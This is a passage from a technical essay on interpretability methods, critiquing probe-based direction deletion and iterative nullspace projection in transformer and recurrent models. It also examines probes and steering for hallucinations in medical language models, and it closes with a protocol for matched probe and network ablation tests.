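The models were a transformer, the design behind most language models, and four networks that update a running state as they read (Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU). Three tasks, five designs and four training runs of each gave 60 cases, and in 58 of them the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. On the bracket task, deleting the direction lowered the models' accuracy by close to a third, while the refitted probe's accuracy didn't fall. The models evidently depended on that direction, but the drop can't show that they needed the information, because the information was still available.

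Deleting any direction along which the activations vary widely might hurt a model's performance. As a control, Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and deleted the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction. These deletions reduced a model's advantage over chance by at most 0.4%, so the damage was specific to the probe's direction.

If the activations hardly vary along the probe's direction, deleting that direction changes almost nothing, whether or not the model uses it. In a pretrained Mamba model on the parity task, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so Jiang treats the model's 0.02% drop as uninformative.

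Jiang used iterative nullspace projection to remove the information properly. This means training a probe, deleting its direction, training another on what remains, and repeating until new probes do no better than chance or a limit is reached. Jiang then deleted all these directions from the running model at once. On the parity and shuffling tasks, this removed between 78% and 98% of the model's advantage over chance in nine of ten combinations of task and design. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. On the bracket task, random deletions did so much damage that the comparison is less clear.

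Jiang's figures for deleting a single direction are inconsistent. The main text reports drops of 0 to 4.9% on parity and shuffling, but an appendix reports drops on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. Full erasure does more damage in both sets of figures, though in the appendix's, deleting a single direction also does considerable damage.

The large drops after erasure are also less surprising than they look, because the erased label is the answer the model has to give. On parity and shuffling, Jiang mostly erased it from the last layer, just before the output. A model that can't use the answer there should fail, but one Mamba model still solved parity after 23 deletions, when a new probe scored 51.4%, against 50% for guessing. The model may have decoded the answer nonlinearly, though little computation remains so close to the output.

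### An unchanged score need not mean redundancy

On parity, Jiang's procedure deleted between 66 and 100 of a layer's 128 directions on average. For a label with two values, however, deleting just the direction of the difference between the two class means is always enough to defeat logistic regression. Deleting it makes the means equal, and a logistic regression with unlimited data then gives every remaining direction a weight of 0. The high counts therefore don't show that the models stored dozens of copies of the label.

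In the example with $h = (y, y)$, the probe's direction is $(1, 0)$, and deleting it leaves the second copy of $y$ intact. The difference between the class means points along $(1, 1)$, and deleting that direction turns every activation into $(0, 0)$. The refitted probe recovers in the first case because the researcher deleted the wrong direction.

Jiang's long series of deletions may therefore have removed much more than the label. Deleting random directions only partly controls for this, because they aren't connected to the task in the way the probe directions are. A more selective test would delete only the difference between the class means or, with more than two classes, one direction fewer than the number of classes.

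A probe's score can also stay the same when a deletion removes information about the target. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the target be $a^2 + b^2$. The best prediction from either variable alone explains half of the target's variance. If a probe can use only one direction, deleting $a$ leaves its score at 50%, because the new probe uses $b$ instead. But $a$ carried information that $b$ does not, so the score of a probe that can use both would fall from 100% to 50%.

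This objection applies only when the refitted probe is imperfect. On the bracket task the refitted probe was perfect, so the remaining activations must contain the whole label. But if a probe scores 80% before and after a deletion, the remaining activations may not contain the lost information, only different information that predicts the label equally well. Training a more flexible probe on the activations before and after the deletion can help to show whether the lost information is still there.

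### From directions to single neurons

Setting a neuron to 0 deletes the direction along its axis, so the refitting check applies to single neurons too. Deleting a single neuron will usually leave even more information behind than deleting the probe's own direction. In the running example, deleting the probe's direction would remove everything the probe can read, because the noise is independent and equally large in every neuron. A probe refitted without neuron 1, the strongest of the 16, still has 93.9% accuracy. Deleting one neuron from a layer of hundreds will rarely remove the information, so it can rarely show whether the network needs it.

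However, researchers often want to know only whether the network depends on a particular neuron. Jiang's objection doesn't apply to that question, because setting the neuron to its mean removes all of its variation, even if other neurons carry the same information. If the network's performance then falls by more than it does for matched random neurons, the network depends on the neuron's variation, regardless of what a refitted probe can recover. If performance doesn't fall, the network can do without the neuron as long as the others stay in place.

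The check on variance also applies to ablations in the network itself, since setting a nearly constant neuron to its mean changes almost nothing. Full erasure works poorly there because removing whole neurons until a refitted probe fails may mean removing most of the layer, which would damage any network.

### Medical hallucinations

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to remove a signal by removing neurons. They trained probes to predict whether a language model would answer a medical question incorrectly, testing three medical models and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B on about 21,000 answers per model, drawn from four question sets. Each probe was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty that took its inputs from one layer's feed-forward neurons around the start of the answer. They ranked the neurons by single-neuron AUROC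 and compared the top-ranked neurons with randomly chosen ones.

The table gives the AUROCs. The last column is for a rule that does not use the activations and scores each answer by the error rate of its question set, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Question set only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.719 |
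| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.770 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.667 |

For BioMistral, the unrounded figures are 0.8084 for the selected neurons and 0.8069 for random ones. The selected neurons did clearly better only in groups smaller than about 50, and their advantage was gone by about 300. Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that many neurons carry overlapping parts of the signal. In every model, the whole layer does worse than 500 random neurons. Adding neurons can't remove information, so the probes with over 11,000 inputs probably fitted chance patterns in the training data.

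The last column makes it unclear whether the probes detect likely errors or only the question set. The models' error rates differed greatly between sets. Meditron's ranged from 5% on one set to 74% on another, so recognising the set is enough for an AUROC of 0.770. A question's format can probably be read from almost any few hundred neurons. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested within single question sets, Meditron's AUROC was only 0.612 and 0.582 on the two largest. The evidence for a signal beyond the question set is stronger for Llama, whose probe did far better than the question set alone and reached 0.859 and 0.785 on the same two sets.

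Vankadaru and colleagues then tried to steer the models by changing activations at the layer where detection worked best. They used the top-ranked neurons, the direction along which activations varied most, and the difference between the class means. They derived these from training examples and tested them on the remaining 20%, with random neurons and unrelated directions as controls. Changing the top-ranked neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger steering did not make answers more accurate, and none of the 16 comparisons between targeted steering and controls was significant after correction.

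Some of these tests had little chance of finding an effect, because one question set produced fewer than 50 wrong answers among the test examples for several models. The steering also changed only one layer. Even so, the interval makes a large advantage over random neurons unlikely. We would expect this if the probes partly detected the question set, because changing a neuron that responds to a question's format shouldn't correct the answer. Gao and colleagues did change models' behaviour by scaling their hallucination neurons, but the clearest effects were on compliance with users, which is a different outcome.

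### A matched pair of tests

To connect a probe result with the network, the researcher has to ablate the same neuron in both the probe's input and the network, using the same examples and replacement value. In the network, the researcher also has to measure an output that should depend on the probed property, and compare the effect with that of ablating random neurons of similar variance.

The two tests must also read and change the same activations, which is easy to get wrong. A Mamba block returns two lists of numbers, and only their sum is the activation that the next block receives. Jiang found that saving the wrong list gives the activations from one block earlier. These differed from the correct activations by 31% of their length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

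The layer where a probe works best may be a poor place to test the network. In a Mamba model with 24 layers, Jiang's probe for bracket depth was most accurate at the last layer, at 99.0%, but deleting the probe's direction there reduced the model's advantage over chance by only 0.7%. Four layers earlier, the same kind of deletion reduced it by 46%.

With these precautions, the two drops support the following conclusions.

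| Drop in the frozen probe | Drop in the network | What the pair supports |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The probe and the network both depend on the neuron, though perhaps for different reasons. |
| Large | Small | The probe depends on the neuron. The network either ignores it or can manage without it. |
| Small | Large | The network depends on the neuron. The probe may get the same information elsewhere, or the neuron may have a different role. |
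| Small | Small | Neither depends on the neuron while the others stay in place. |

When both drops are large, the researcher can test whether the network uses the neuron for the same property by replacing its value with one from the other class. For example, if a language model uses a neuron to recognize ambiguous questions, giving that neuron its typical "ambiguous" value on a clear question should make the model ask for clarification more often, and shouldn't affect its performance on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. If the model becomes worse at everything, the neuron probably has a more general role.
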